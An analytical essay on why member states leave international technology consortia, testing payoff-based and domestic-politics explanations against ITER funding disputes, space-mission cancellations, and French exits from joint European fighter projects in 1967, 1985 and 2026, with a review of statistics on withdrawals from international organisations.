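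But the spending bill gave the fusion programme $229.75 million, $1.59 million more than the administration had requested, and encouraged work on designs other than the tokamak. Congress does not seem to have run out of money for fusion at that point; the shortage was in the years ahead. *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000) recounts that Congress had cut the programme by about 40% in 1995 and told it to expect level budgets. A share of an $11 billion reactor would not fit into a budget of that size, and the Senate Appropriations Committee called ITER's demise "inevitable" for that reason. Rowberg also records that House appropriators had doubts about the deal itself, including whether the tokamak was the best technology and whether the partners would meet their commitments.

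The United States also broke no promise in 1998. It had kept to the agreement until the agreement expired, and Congress expected the department to deliver a model magnet coil that it still owed. In Putnam's terms, ratification failed but the United States did not defect.

The partners then redesigned the reactor, and its projected cost fell from $10 billion to $5 billion. On 30 January 2003 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would rejoin the negotiations. His administration expected to pay about 10% of the construction cost, or $500 million over eight years, according to Physics Today's *US Plans to Rejoin ITER Collaboration* (2003). This decision fits the payoff view, since Congress had found the reactor too expensive and its projected cost had halved.

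Domestic politics still played a part in the US return to ITER. Ray Orbach, the official who had pushed hardest for it, argued that fusion would help against global warming. Bush did not share his alarm about the climate, and his administration instead tied ITER to its plan for hydrogen-powered cars. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2003) lists fuel for such cars and less dependence on imported oil among the benefits. A new government's priorities can bring a member in as well as push it out, but a membership that depends on one administration's interest in hydrogen cars is not very secure.

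The ITER construction agreement came into force on 24 October 2007, and the United States defaulted on it about two months later. The administration had asked for $160 million for ITER in 2008, and in June 2007 the appropriations committees of both houses recommended the full $427.9 million for fusion research, including ITER. The final bill in December provided $289.2 million for fusion, with $10.7 million for ITER-related research but nothing for the American contribution to ITER itself. It also barred the Department of Energy from moving money within the fusion programme to fill the gap. AIP's *ITER* (2008) called the outcome "completely unexpected". The department called it disappointing and began looking for ways to meet its commitment.

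This is the clearest case for the domestic view. No rival reactor appeared between June and December, the executive wanted to pay, and neither committee had proposed the cut. The House committee had complained that ITER was leaving less money for other fusion research, but still recommended the funding. The United States stayed a member while its funding for ITER fell from $90 million in 2007 to $37 million in 2008 and then rose to $180 million in 2009, by the Congressional Research Service's figures in 2023 prices.

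The United States also stayed while its estimated bill grew. In 2008 the department expected to spend between $2.1 billion and $3.2 billion in 2023 prices, and by the end of 2023 it expected to spend $6.5 billion. The payoff view can explain this, because a member that has already delivered most of its components has less left to pay for the same reactor. But cost alone doesn't predict when the United States leaves.

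### New governments and inherited projects

An American president can also cancel what a predecessor agreed. In 1981, in the first months of the Reagan administration, budget cuts forced NASA to give up one of three missions. It kept the space telescope and the Galileo mission to Jupiter, and gave up the International Solar Polar Mission, a joint project with the European Space Agency (ESA). The Space Review's *Does NASA have an international future?* explains that the Europeans protested because they had assumed NASA would follow their own practice of never cancelling an international programme to relieve national ones.

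In 2002 NASA cancelled a crew return vehicle for the International Space Station, again for budget reasons, and Germany lost the time and money it had spent designing the nose cone. According to The Space Review, these episodes happened because no administration is obliged to continue what an earlier one began. But it also describes how Bill Clinton took over Ronald Reagan's space station in 1993 and turned it into the international one, which the United States saw through.

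The clearest case of a member repeatedly leaving and returning is the United States at UNESCO, the United Nations' educational, scientific and cultural organisation. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, recount that it left under Reagan, returned under George W. Bush, left under Donald Trump and returned under Joe Biden. It is due to leave again under Trump at the end of December 2026. They attribute the returns partly to UNESCO's reforms and partly to other American aims, such as support for the Iraq war and competition with China. UNESCO does not build anything, so it is only a loose parallel for a technology consortium.

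The same caution applies to the largest recent batch of departures. On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered American agencies to leave 66 international bodies, 31 of them within the United Nations system. The White House said in *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) that they "no longer serve American interests". The full list, in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), contains no project to build a large shared machine, and neither ITER nor CERN is on it. The entries closest to a research consortium are the Inter-American Institute for Global Change Research, the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine, and a forum of European highway research laboratories.

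The order is still evidence of how a government decides to leave. In February 2025, two weeks after taking office, Trump commissioned a single review of every international organisation and treaty, which led to one memorandum listing 66 bodies to leave. A change in Washington is a much more plausible explanation than all 66 becoming worse deals at about the same time. But the review was selective. The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find only a handful of them on the list. They suspect that the State Department and other agencies defended membership of the organisations in which they valued having a vote.

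The memorandum did not cover ITER, but the administration proposed cutting its funding. Congress provided $200 million for ITER in 2025 and $170.7 million in 2026. For 2027 the administration requested $77.5 million, a cut of 55%, while asking for $42.8 million more for other fusion research, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. The White House called ITER "overbudget" and proposed to spend the savings on domestic fusion technologies. A year earlier, the department's *Fusion Energy Sciences FY 2026 Congressional Justification* had linked a smaller request to a reassessment of ITER's place in American strategy.

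The United States now has something like an alternative to ITER, which it lacked in 1998. The Congressional Research Service reports that at least 45 companies, 25 of them American, are developing commercial fusion, and that the industry has raised more than $7.1 billion. In a trade association's survey, 70% of the companies expected fusion to supply the grid by the end of 2035, four years before ITER is due to be fully operational, though companies raising money have an incentive to be optimistic. A National Academies panel had warned that leaving ITER could jeopardise the American pursuit of commercial fusion, according to AIP's *National Academies Panel Warns Against US Withdrawal From ITER* (2018), and a federal advisory panel still rated ITER "absolutely central" in 2024. If the United States does leave, better alternatives and domestic politics will both be plausible explanations.

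The administration and Congress have also switched positions on funding. In 1998 and 2007 the administration wanted to pay and Congress refused. For 2026 the administration requested $744.8 million for fusion as a whole, including ITER, and Congress provided $805.7 million. Foreign partners therefore have to follow both branches to judge whether the United States will pay.

### Ministries with fixed budgets

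When a science ministry has to save money within a fixed budget, most of its spending is awkward to cut, because laboratory staff have contracts and university rectors lobby the minister. A subscription to an international consortium is easier to cut because it is a single large payment, often in a foreign currency, and most of the consortium's employees vote in other countries.

Austria's quarrel with CERN in May 2009 fits this description. The science minister, Johannes Hahn, could free money for other research by cancelling one subscription, but the damage to Austria's reputation as a partner would have fallen on the whole government. The chancellor, Werner Faymann, who answered for that government, overruled him. The researchers' petition may have influenced Faymann more than any wider view of Austria's interests. In either case, the reversal had a domestic cause, because CERN had not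 offered Austria better terms.

Britain's withdrawal from the International Linear Collider shows how a budget shortfall can push a country out of a project that it has no international obligation to fund. The collider was a proposed particle accelerator that physicists from Europe, Asia and the Americas were designing together. In 2007 the Science and Technology Facilities Council, the new public body that paid for British particle physics and astronomy, found that it was about £80 million short over three years. That December it announced that it would stop investing in the collider. It kept paying Britain's subscription to CERN, which was far larger but which a treaty protected.

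The council also doubted the project because it saw no practicable route to building the collider on a reasonable timescale. AIP reported that in June 2007 the House Appropriations Committee also expected a delay because the estimated cost had grown, and its Senate counterpart feared that the collider would crowd out other research. The collider remains unbuilt, which supports the council's judgement. Britain, which had no other linear collider to join, probably left when it did because of the shortfall, and the collider was probably on the list of cuts because its prospects were weak.

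NASA's partners have had similar experiences. ExoMars began as a European mission to Mars and grew into a joint programme, with one European and one American rover due for launch in 2018. NASA then told ESA that it could not afford its rover. ESA had to stop work on its part of the mission, and the agencies tentatively planned one shared rover instead, according to the trade newspaper SpaceNews. ESA was also choosing its next large science mission from three concepts, two of which depended on NASA. It asked the design teams to scale each back to something Europe could build alone.

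ESA's science director, Alvaro Gimenez, concluded that the agency should avoid missions it could not afford without a large outside contribution. SpaceNews accepted the logic but pointed out that nobody would then attempt anything on the scale of the Cassini mission to Saturn. His conclusion also makes the two explanations harder to separate. A budget cut in one country led its partner to prepare to work alone, and a partner that can work alone has a better outside option in the next negotiation. An analyst studying the case ten years later might see only the outside option and miss the budget cut that led to it.

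### What a budget cut reveals

The payoff view can explain this evidence well. When money is short, a government that drops the consortium and keeps its own laboratories shows that it values the consortium less, which economists call revealed preference. On this account, the crisis only exposes an existing weakness in the deal. The ITER record gives this some support. In 1998, Congress gave fusion research slightly more than the administration had requested while closing down the American part of ITER. The bill that cancelled the 2008 payment also provided an extra $6 million to run three American fusion machines.

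Defenders of the domestic view reply that the choice reveals the preferences of the office that made it, and that this office did not bear the whole loss. Suppose a science ministry has to save 20 and can do so in either of two ways:

| What the ministry gives up | Saving | Loss to the ministry | Loss to the rest of the country | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership of the consortium | 20 | 8 | 22 | 30 |
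| A domestic research programme | 20 | 12 | 3 | 15 |

The ministry leaves the consortium because it loses 8 by leaving and 12 by staying. The country as a whole loses 30 if the ministry leaves and 15 if it stays. Someone who treated the country as a single player would conclude that it valued the domestic programme more than the consortium, when the reverse is true. The table also omits the other members' losses, such as Germany's nose cone, which nobody in the departing country has to take into account.

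In this example, if the foreign partners offer the country's firms more contracts, the 22 goes up but the science ministry still leaves. Another department could keep the country in by paying the science ministry a little over 4, the difference between 12 and 8, to choose the other cut. Because that payment would be between two ministries in the same capital, foreign partners can encourage it only by making sure that the foreign and industry ministries know the science ministry is about to leave.

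The reply fits Austria, where a minister responsible for a narrow budget made the decision and a chancellor responsible for a wider one reversed it. It fits Congress less well, because Congress is responsible for the whole federal budget, but Congress does divide its work among separate bills. The 1998 decision on ITER was part of a bill for energy and water projects, in which fusion competed with the cleanup of uranium plants. Nothing in that bill covered the diplomatic harm of leaving.

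The 2007 default is hard to explain with a simple version of revealed preference, which would imply that Congress thought ITER worth nothing in December 2007 and worth its largest contribution yet a year later. A valuation that changes so quickly is of little use for calculating what a coalition is worth. A more cynical interpretation is that Congress skipped the payment deliberately. The United States kept its membership despite missing the payment, and the other six members went on with the reactor. A legislature that can skip a year with so few consequences may do it whenever money is tight, which would be voluntary defection even though the Department of Energy sincerely wanted to pay.

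## Telling the two explanations apart: the European fighter projects

Congress's refusal to pay for ITER in December 2007 fits either explanation, depending on what one assumes Congress wanted, and many other exits are ambiguous in the same way. The payoff view becomes circular when the only evidence for a government's preferences is the exit they are supposed to explain. If a government leaves a project that looked cheap and useful, a defender of the view can always say that it must have placed a high value on independence or on jobs in one region, so no exit could count against the argument.

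The domestic view has a similar weakness, because democracies are rarely far from an election or a budget dispute. France broke with its partners over a fighter in June 1967, August 1985 and June 2026, each time within a year of a French national election. The timing could be coincidence, since about two-thirds of all months between 1965 and 1988 were within a year of a presidential or parliamentary vote. At that rate, three exits on random dates would all fall that close to an election about one time in three.

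Researchers can avoid both problems by specifying the explanation before they look at the outcome. For payoffs, they should use estimates that officials made at the time, such as Benn's forecasts of aircraft sales, and ignore benefits that nobody mentioned until afterwards. For shocks, they should show that the election or budget cut changed somebody's decision, not just that it happened in the same year.

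### What each explanation predicts

| Evidence | If members leave for better alternatives | If domestic shocks drive them out |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Exit follows a rise in the joint cost or a better alternative, often just before a costly new phase | Exit follows a budget cut, an election or a change of minister |
| Alternative before the exit | It exists, at least as a costed plan | It may not exist, and the government does without or starts looking later |
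| Better terms | A large enough improvement keeps the member | They have little effect unless they relieve the pressure at home |
| Unrelated projects | Exits are scattered | The member leaves or cuts several at once |
| New government | It stays out unless the terms or alternatives have changed | It may return on the old terms |

Timing is the weakest of these tests because governments often schedule project phases to fit their budgets. A country's exit from several projects at once is better evidence of a domestic shock, since unrelated projects rarely become bad deals in the same month. But a fall in the currency makes every foreign subscription more expensive at once, so exits caused by worse payoffs can look like the result of a domestic political shock.

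The response to better terms is the most useful test, as the three-member example shows. Including C raises the cost of the machine by 20, from 80 to 100. So far C has wanted the machine in any case, but suppose its air force changes its plans and the machine is now worth only 15 to C. A and B won't accept less than 20 from C, and C won't pay more than 15. The payoff view predicts that C will leave, and exit is efficient because keeping C would mean spending 20 to provide something worth 15.

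Suppose instead that the benefit falls only to 25. C will refuse the equal share of 33⅓, but any share between 20 and 25 would leave C better off than leaving and cost A and B no more than building by themselves. If C paid 22, A 42 and B 36, C would gain 3, A and B would together save 2, and no pair could do better without the third member. If C left at this point, the three would lose a joint gain of 5, so its exit would count against the payoff view.

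The partners might still have a reason not to offer 22. If C gets a discount, B may claim that its own air force has doubts so that it gets one too, and A may prefer losing C to renegotiating everyone's share. Fair return can also rule out a discount. Both reasons belong to the payoff view, but they explain only why A and B made no offer. If they did offer 22 and C turned it down, the explanation must lie inside C.

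Nobody outside C knows whether the benefit is 15 or 25, but C's next move gives some indication. If it goes without the machine, the benefit was probably low. If it spends 40 on a machine of its own, somebody in C thought that machine was worth at least 40, so C can't have left because it lost interest. C has also chosen to spend 6⅔ more than its 33⅓ share of the joint machine, so its own machine must offer something the joint one lacked. The next question is who in C benefits from the difference.

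### France leaves the swing-wing aircraft, 1967

In May 1965 Britain and France agreed to develop two military aircraft together. One became the Jaguar, a light attack aircraft, with the French firm Breguet leading the design. The other was the Anglo-French variable-geometry aircraft, a larger machine with wings that would swing back for high speed. The British Aircraft Corporation was to lead its design, with Dassault as the junior partner, and in return France was to lead on the engine.

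The French government withdrew in June 1967, saying it could not afford the aircraft. But it was already paying Dassault to build a swing-wing aircraft called the Mirage G, which flew that autumn. The political scientists Marc DeVore and Moritz Weiss, who compare French and British decisions on combat aircraft, conclude that France withdrew because of the Mirage G. France therefore had an alternative before it left, as the payoff view requires.

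The budget explanation is somewhat plausible, because France was paying for a new nuclear force at the time. But France stayed in the Jaguar and Concorde projects, and three months later signed the Airbus memorandum. A general shortage of money should have hurt those projects too. The electoral explanation is even weaker. De Gaulle's supporters had only just kept their majority in the parliamentary election of March 1967, but he and his defence minister, Pierre Messmer, still held the posts they had held when France joined.

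France's next purchase complicates the payoff view. It never put the Mirage G into service and instead chose the Mirage F1, a smaller Dassault aircraft without swing wings. Perhaps swing wings were not worth the money to France, whoever built them. Its exit would then be efficient, like C's when its benefit falls to 15. But if the French government had concluded this by June 1967, it had little reason to keep paying for the Mirage G. Paul Stehlin, a former chief of staff of the French air force, gave a less flattering explanation, complaining that French procurement usually served to build up an important industry, with less thought given to how useful the weapons would be.

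Dassault benefited from the break. In 1965 it had 8,000 employees and Breguet had 4,000, and in 1967 it took over Breguet. As the new French partner in the Jaguar, it then had a half-share in that aircraft and a competing one of its own, the Mirage F1. Foreign customers bought 457 Mirage F1s and 192 Jaguars, and the British firm negotiated all four Jaguar export contracts against stiff French opposition. France never left the Jaguar project, so a count of formal exits would record the project as a success.

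### France leaves the Eurofighter, 1985

In the early 1980s Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and Spain tried to agree on a common fighter for the 1990s, but they disagreed about its weight. France wanted 8,500 kilograms, partly because its navy needed to fly the aircraft from carriers, and Britain wanted 11,000. West Germany suggested 9,500, which was closer to the French figure. The partners also accepted a French demand that Dassault be prime contractor, running the project and assigning work to the other firms, though West Germany agreed reluctantly.

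France left anyway. On 2 August 1985 Émile Blanc, who ran the French arms procurement agency, asked the defence minister, Charles Hernu, for permission to withdraw. Hernu trusted his judgement and agreed. Dassault was already building a demonstrator for the Rafale, the national alternative, and the demonstrator flew in July 1986.

Of the fighter cases, this one comes closest to C turning down a share of 22. The partners had improved their offer on the point that mattered most to the French side, which still turned it down. One possible explanation is that the aircraft was still too heavy for a carrier, which sets a hard weight limit. Another is that a heavier aircraft would have been harder to export, and Dassault's business depended on exports.

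Exports do make building alone much more attractive. Dassault exported 1,717 of the 2,841 combat aircraft it built between 1960 and 1995, or about 60%. The three joint aircraft with British participation, the Jaguar, the Tornado and the Eurofighter, had sold 387 abroad, or 26% of all orders. The earlier example of a country that would spend 100 on its own fighter can show how much exports matter. Fixed costs are 35, production gets 15% cheaper with each doubling of output, and we assume foreign customers pay their full share of both.

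| Arrangement | Cost to the country |
|---|---|
| Alone, without exports | 100 |
| Alone, exporting at Dassault's rate | 66 |
| With one equal partner, exporting at the joint projects' rate | 64 |
| With two equal partners, exporting at that rate | 55 |
| With four equal partners, exporting at that rate | 47 |

A successful exporter gains only 2 from having one partner, so France gave up very little money when it left Britain in 1967. When it left four partners in 1985, it gave up 19. The joint fighter would have had to cost about 40% more than the formula allows before France did better alone. The figures are crude, because the partners were not equal and the export rates include sales after 1985. But they suggest that somebody in France valued a national design highly, and that cost alone did not decide the matter.

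A budget crisis explains France's exit even less well. The Socialist government had pursued austerity since 1983, and a government short of money should want to share the cost of a fighter. France took on the whole cost instead. It also stayed in Airbus and the European Space Agency.

Changes of minister and government provide another test. Hernu resigned in September 1985 after French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior*, and the Socialists lost their majority in March 1986. Neither Hernu's Socialist successor nor the conservative minister who followed took France back into the Eurofighter. If the exit had been one minister's mistake or one party's policy, a new government could have reversed it before anyone had built many aircraft.

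Tucker's *Partners and rivals* attributes the break to the narrow gap between the French and German firms. The press coverage he cites is similar: one German headline from September 1985 reported that Dassault felt strong enough on its own. However, his model also allows for compensation. In 1985 the weaker side offered something very like that, leadership of the project, and the stronger side still left.

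The model can accommodate this by assuming that France's sensitivity to losing ground outweighed the value of the offer, but that is the circularity problem again. Tucker partly guards against this by likening his coefficient for this sensitivity to one that the political scientist Joseph Grieco had proposed, with conditions that can be checked in advance. Sensitivity should be higher when the partner is a long-term adversary, when the issue is security and when the state's relative power is declining. In 1985 the issue was security but the partners were allies, so the conditions conflict and don't settle how large the coefficient should have been.

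### The Franco-German fighter, 2026

Emmanuel Macron and Angela Merkel launched the Future Combat Air System in 2017, and Spain joined later. The project's fighter was to replace the Rafale and the Eurofighter from about 2040. Dassault, which was to lead work on the fighter, represented only France, while its main subcontractor, Airbus, represented both Germany and Spain.

The fighter failed after the two firms had argued for years over leadership and shares of the work (Linnemann 2026, *Schweden oder Briten*). The governments also disagreed. France needs an aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons and land on a carrier, but Friedrich Merz said that Germany needed neither, Rinke reported. A joint aircraft with both features would have cost Germany more without being worth more to it, which is the kind of overrun that the partnership itself creates.

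It isn't clear which country left. The headline of Lausson's *Successeur du Rafale* (2026) refers to Germany's withdrawal, while hartpunkt's *Kampfflugzeugentwicklung* (2026) refers to a break with Dassault. According to Space War's *Spain says end of joint fighter jet project 'worrying for Europe'*, a German official said Merz and Macron agreed that the companies would not be able to come together. Spain's defence minister, Margarita Robles, complained that industry's interests had come before Europe's security. Blaming the companies let both leaders avoid blaming each other. Without seeing the final offers, an outsider can't tell whether either side refused terms that would have left it better off.

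Neither country was cutting its defence budget. At the end of June the French Senate approved a €36 billion increase in defence spending for 2026 to 2030 (Public Sénat, *Avion de combat du futur*, 2026). France was ten months from a presidential election, but Macron had launched the project, could not stand again and had spent months trying to save it. Germany's change of chancellor is the best candidate for a domestic shock, because Merz had inherited the project and openly questioned the need for a crewed fighter. But his government then looked for another crewed fighter, which suggests that it objected to this aircraft or this partner.

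The timing fits the payoff view. The project's existing contracts were due to end in 2026 (Sprenger, 2026, *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech*), so the members had to decide whether to commit to the next, more expensive phase.

The two sides had very different alternatives. Two days after the news broke, the French armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, told the Senate that France could build its next fighter by 2040. In Boursorama's *Quel successeur au Rafale sans le Scaf* (2026), she adds that the money already invested in the joint project would help. A consortium can thus improve its members' outside options, because engineers keep what they learned when the partnership ends.

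Germany had several options but no plan. One was to buy more American F-35s, according to Sprenger's *After FCAS demise, Germany's options include ordering more F-35 warplanes* (2026). The defence minister, Boris Pistorius, later said that German industry could not develop such an aircraft alone, as *Pistorius will bis März Entscheidung über Kampfjet-Kooperation* reports. On a strict version of the payoff view, a member with no better alternative should have stayed. Germany may have judged that the joint fighter was no longer possible, and so lost nothing by admitting it. But then the deadlock caused the exit, and we still need to explain the deadlock.

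### What the three countries have done since June

France has gone furthest with a national programme. In September its procurement agency placed the first contracts for the Rafale F5, an improved version of the current aircraft, with Dassault, Safran, Thales and MBDA. Boero (2026), in *Ça s'accélère grandement pour le futur Rafale F5 français*, expected the full launch by the end of the year. Lausson reported in October that the armed forces ministry plans to start the prototype phase for the next aircraft in 2027 and start developing the production model in 2029. He left open whether Sweden or India might take part.

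France has fewer partners to share the cost of independence than it had hoped. Leclerc (2026), in *« C'est fini. C'est derrière nous. »*, put that cost at €5 billion without a contribution from the United Arab Emirates. Dassault's chief executive, Éric Trappier, has not ruled out foreign partners. According to Boursorama's *Super Rafale* (2026), he said in August that his company did not do co-development but could offer cooperation. Presumably he meant that others may contribute to a Dassault aircraft but not share in its design. He expected what he called a "Super Rafale" between 2033 and 2035, several years before the joint fighter would have arrived.

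German industry moved as quickly as French industry, but the German government did not. Space War's *German consortium hopes to build new fighter jet after FCAS collapse* reported that, two days after the announcement, Airbus and seven other companies were about to launch an alliance to build a new fighter. The government has since been weighing whether to join the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), a British, Italian and Japanese fighter project, or start a new project with Sweden and Spain. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, raised GCAP with Merz in Berlin on 8 October, and the two governments agreed to talks between officials.

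Two weeks later an internal paper from the German defence ministry leaked. It described a partnership with Sweden and Spain as more advantageous and more promising than GCAP, because the three countries had similar military needs and started from comparable positions. Linnemann points out that the paper was not a government decision, and that someone might have leaked it to improve Germany's bargaining position with the GCAP countries. Under the outside-option principle, such a leak would help only if the Swedish option was good enough for Germany to take. The British had some reason to doubt that it was, because Sweden had made no firm commitment and was at an earlier stage of planning. There was also no guarantee that Airbus would get on better with Saab, the Swedish manufacturer, than it had with Dassault.

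GCAP is further along, but Pistorius said on 7 November that Germany had to check whether joining late would cause delays that the members could hardly accept. He expected a decision in principle by the end of March 2027. Ten days later, *Kampfjet-Nachfolge* (Linnemann, 2026) reported criticism from Italy. On 26 November hartpunkt still described the government as exploring both options, while Volker Mayer-Lay, the Christian Democrat who reports on the air force in parliament, favoured Sweden and Spain, perhaps with Canada.

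Spain had the least control over the fighter's fate and has tried hardest to keep its place in a successor. It continued work on the "combat cloud", the network linking aircraft and drones, and made contact with Sweden (Fernández 2026, *Espanya continuarà creant un núvol de combat aeri*). Space War's *Spanish firms ready to build new fighter jet after failed project* reports that six Spanish companies offered to work on a new joint aircraft and warned against further delay. In July the defence ministry set aside more than €1 billion to maintain the skills of firms such as Indra and Airbus while it negotiated with Germany (Pita 2026, *Defensa lanza un plan de transición de 1.000 millones*).

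The Spanish government has kept up this spending since calling a general election for 29 November, approving more than €26 billion of defence programmes, including Eurofighters, according to El Español's *El Gobierno aprueba más de 26.000 millones en programas de Defensa* (2026). Spain seems to have used public money to protect its options from the delay.

The next change of government in France will help test the two explanations. If the president elected in spring 2027 revives the joint fighter on the terms that failed in 2026, that will give the domestic explanation considerable support. But the test will be useful only before France signs contracts for its own prototype and Germany chooses new partners. After that, both countries will have different alternatives, and either explanation could account for their staying apart.

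### Is the player the state or the firm?

In all three cases, Dassault had a national aircraft to offer and preferred it to a joint one that it did not fully control. If the player is Dassault, the payoff view can explain the French exits fairly easily. The firm gave up a share of the design work on a joint aircraft for nearly all of it on a national one. It valued owning the Rafale more than leading the Eurofighter, even if France as a whole could have saved money with the joint project.

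But Dassault can't leave a consortium by itself, because it needs the French state to pay for the alternative. Together they can build a fighter without foreign partners. The state can't design one itself, so Dassault can veto French participation in any joint fighter that needs French engineers. In 1965 the state could still turn to Breguet, but Dassault later took over Breguet and removed that choice.

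When a foreign partner offers France a smaller share of the bill, the saving therefore goes to the state rather than to Dassault, the party that needs persuading. The state could pass on enough of the saving to compensate Dassault for the lost design work, or it could threaten not to fund a national aircraft, which would make a joint one the firm's best prospect. French governments have not done either convincingly, and scholars disagree about why.

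In a later study of European weapons projects between 1975 and 1985, Moravcsik argues that governments and producers want different things. Heads of government tend to favour joint projects for diplomatic and budgetary reasons. Firms that can develop and export a weapon alone resist sharing it, while weaker firms welcome a partner. This difference explains why Dassault was a difficult partner and why Spanish companies are now willing ones. The study is part of a collection that applied Putnam's two-level game, and in those terms the producers shape the win-set.

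DeVore and Weiss object that strong producers do not always win. British aircraft makers also lobbied for promising national designs, but British governments imposed joint projects on them. France and Britain had similar resources and security problems, so neither the balance of power nor the strength of the industry seems to explain why they behaved differently. DeVore and Weiss point to how each country organises its economy. In France, the officials who buy weapons and the executives who sell them belong to the same small elite, which lets a large contractor block decisions it dislikes. The British government keeps more distance from its suppliers and can overrule them.

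The 1985 decision is DeVore and Weiss's best evidence. Blanc, the official who asked to withdraw, had studied at the same two engineering schools as Serge Dassault, and he later ran Snecma, a state-owned maker of jet engines. This does not prove that he acted for the company. He may have sincerely believed that France should keep the ability to design a fighter, and he may have been right. The collapse of the joint fighter project in 2026 is a fairer test, because it came long after DeVore and Weiss published their argument. A French president wanted the project, tried for months to save it, and failed because the firms would not agree. That is roughly what DeVore and Weiss would have expected, although Germany's different military needs would have strained the project under any contractor.

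Two countries are a narrow basis for a theory about types of economy, and the French veto is not absolute. France stayed in the Jaguar project, built the Alpha Jet with West Germany and remained in the Future Combat Air System for nine years. Dassault also led nEUROn, an experimental drone built with firms from five other European countries and flown in 2012. The company seems willing to work with partners that accept its leadership and are far from being its equals, as Tucker's model would predict. Britain left Airbus in 1969, although its government was supposedly the kind that could impose cooperation.

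If DeVore and Weiss are right, the cause of the French exits was domestic but was not a shock. Dassault and the French state had a close relationship both when France joined each project and when it left. That constant relationship can explain why France breaks with its partners more often than Britain does, but not why it signed in 1965 and withdrew in 1967. The approach of an expensive commitment explains the timing better, since the members split in 1985 and 2026 when they had to choose a design or pay for a new phase.

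Counting these institutions as shocks would make the domestic view as hard to test as a payoff view that adds benefits after the event. They fit more naturally into the payoff calculation, where they determine whose gains and losses count. Before June 2026, an analyst could have given Dassault its own row in the table and asked what would make a joint fighter better for the firm than a national one. Germany would have been harder to analyze this way, since it had no comparable champion for a national aircraft and no agreed replacement when the joint one failed.

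## What the statistics on treaty bodies, alliances and war coalitions show

Dassault was a partner in all three fighter projects that France left or saw collapse, so those cases may reflect one company more than governments in general. Larger samples reduce that problem, and political scientists have counted departures from international organisations, military alliances that ended early and troop withdrawals from wars. Few of these organisations build anything, so the results apply to consortia only as far as consortium members face similar choices.

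### How often members leave

Most of the evidence on withdrawals from international organisations comes from the political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas. Their first study, in 2019, covered 493 organisations since 1945 and about 200 withdrawals. For their book, *Exit from International Organizations* (2025), they searched news archives back to 1914 and found 387 withdrawals by 2022, or three to four a year, with no recent increase. They count only bodies with a treaty, at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. CERN meets that definition, but a fighter-jet project that governments run through contracts with firms generally does not.

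Exit is very rare by this measure. Weyrauch (2021), in *Exit from intergovernmental organizations*, notes that the models in the 2019 study used up to about 420,000 observations, each of them one country's membership of one organisation in one year. With about 200 withdrawals, that is roughly one exit per 2,100 years of membership. At that rate, a project like ITER, with seven members and a 35-year agreement, would have about an 11% chance of losing at least one member over that period.

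That figure is almost certainly too low for a large machine, because leaving a typical treaty body saves very little. The Seychelles objected to a yearly contribution of $550,000 when it left the Southern African Development Community in 2003, a tiny fraction of what the United States pays for ITER.

The total also depends on what researchers count. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer, whom Weyrauch cites, counted exits from treaties, including treaties with no associated organisation, and found 1,574 between 1945 and 2004, or about 26 a year.

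Trouble in a consortium often takes forms that neither count covers. The 2019 data leave out withheld contributions and withdrawals from individual projects, so they would not include Congress's refusal to pay for ITER in December 2007 or Britain's departure from the linear collider. Both cases strongly support the domestic view, so the data probably understate how much budgets matter.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas estimate that governments do not carry out about 90% of their threats to leave. This figure doesn't favour either explanation, because it includes both threats dropped after a member used its alternative to bargain, as the payoff view expects, and threats dropped because of events at home. In 2018 the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, but it stayed after negotiating lower costs. In 2020 Donald Trump gave notice that the United States would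 leave the World Health Organization, and Joe Biden cancelled the withdrawal on taking office.

### Members that drift away from the rest

In the 2019 study, the strongest predictors of withdrawal were the distance between a country's preferences and those of the other members, and whether other members were leaving too. Levels of democracy came next. Nationalism in government made no detectable difference. In their 2026 brief, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas add that countries whose power is declining leave more often. They explain this as a bargaining decision, in which a declining country expects to have less influence later and so takes the drastic step of withdrawing now, while a rising one can wait.

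The finding about preferences seems to support the payoff view, since a member that disagrees with the others gets less of what it wants. But a country can become an outlier either because the organisation changes its policy or because the country changes its own. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission agreed to a moratorium on commercial whaling. Japan still wanted to hunt whales, and after many failed negotiations it announced its departure in 2018. The United States, by contrast, has moved away from most other countries on climate policy and arms control, partly because its voters elected a different president. Both cases appear in the data as a growing distance between one member and the rest, although Japan faced a worse deal and the United States underwent a domestic shock.

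Declining power is ambiguous in the same way, because a country in decline may be short of both money at home and influence abroad.

Votes in the UN General Assembly, which researchers usually use to measure countries' preferences, are also a poor guide to what countries want from a consortium. They show whether countries agree on issues such as the Middle East or nuclear disarmament, but they would not have shown that France needed a fighter light enough for an aircraft carrier and Germany did not.

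Evidence that better alternatives draw members away is harder to find in these data. Organisations with many rivals in the same field and region do not seem to lose members more often, but this is a weak test, because a rival matters only if the member would prefer it. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) provides more direct evidence. It lists 30 withdrawals by states that had to leave one organisation to join another. Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, for example, left a Central European free trade area in 2004 to join the European Union. Such cases make up about 8% of known withdrawals. The share of members leaving for better alternatives could be higher, since a member can also do so when no rule forces it to choose.

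### Nationalist leaders and divided cabinets

The political scientist Seung-Whan Choi examined the 2019 result on nationalism and concluded the opposite, that nationalism is an important cause of withdrawal. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas replied to him in *On IGO withdrawal by states vs leaders, and exogenous measures for inference* (2021). The disagreement is partly about whether to attribute an exit to a state or to its leader, and whether a measure of nationalism is exogenous, meaning that the exit it is supposed to explain does not affect it. If researchers call a leader nationalist partly because he left an organisation, they will find that nationalists leave even if nationalism did not cause the exit.

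A country's leader changes much faster than its interests do. If Choi is right, an election can therefore lead to an exit even though the organisation is worth as much as before.

The 2026 brief defends the original finding by pointing out that many nationalist and populist governments never leave anything. This shows that nationalism doesn't always lead to withdrawal, but not that it has no effect. The same objection would apply to the brief's preferred explanation, unusual preferences, because most countries that have them also stay.

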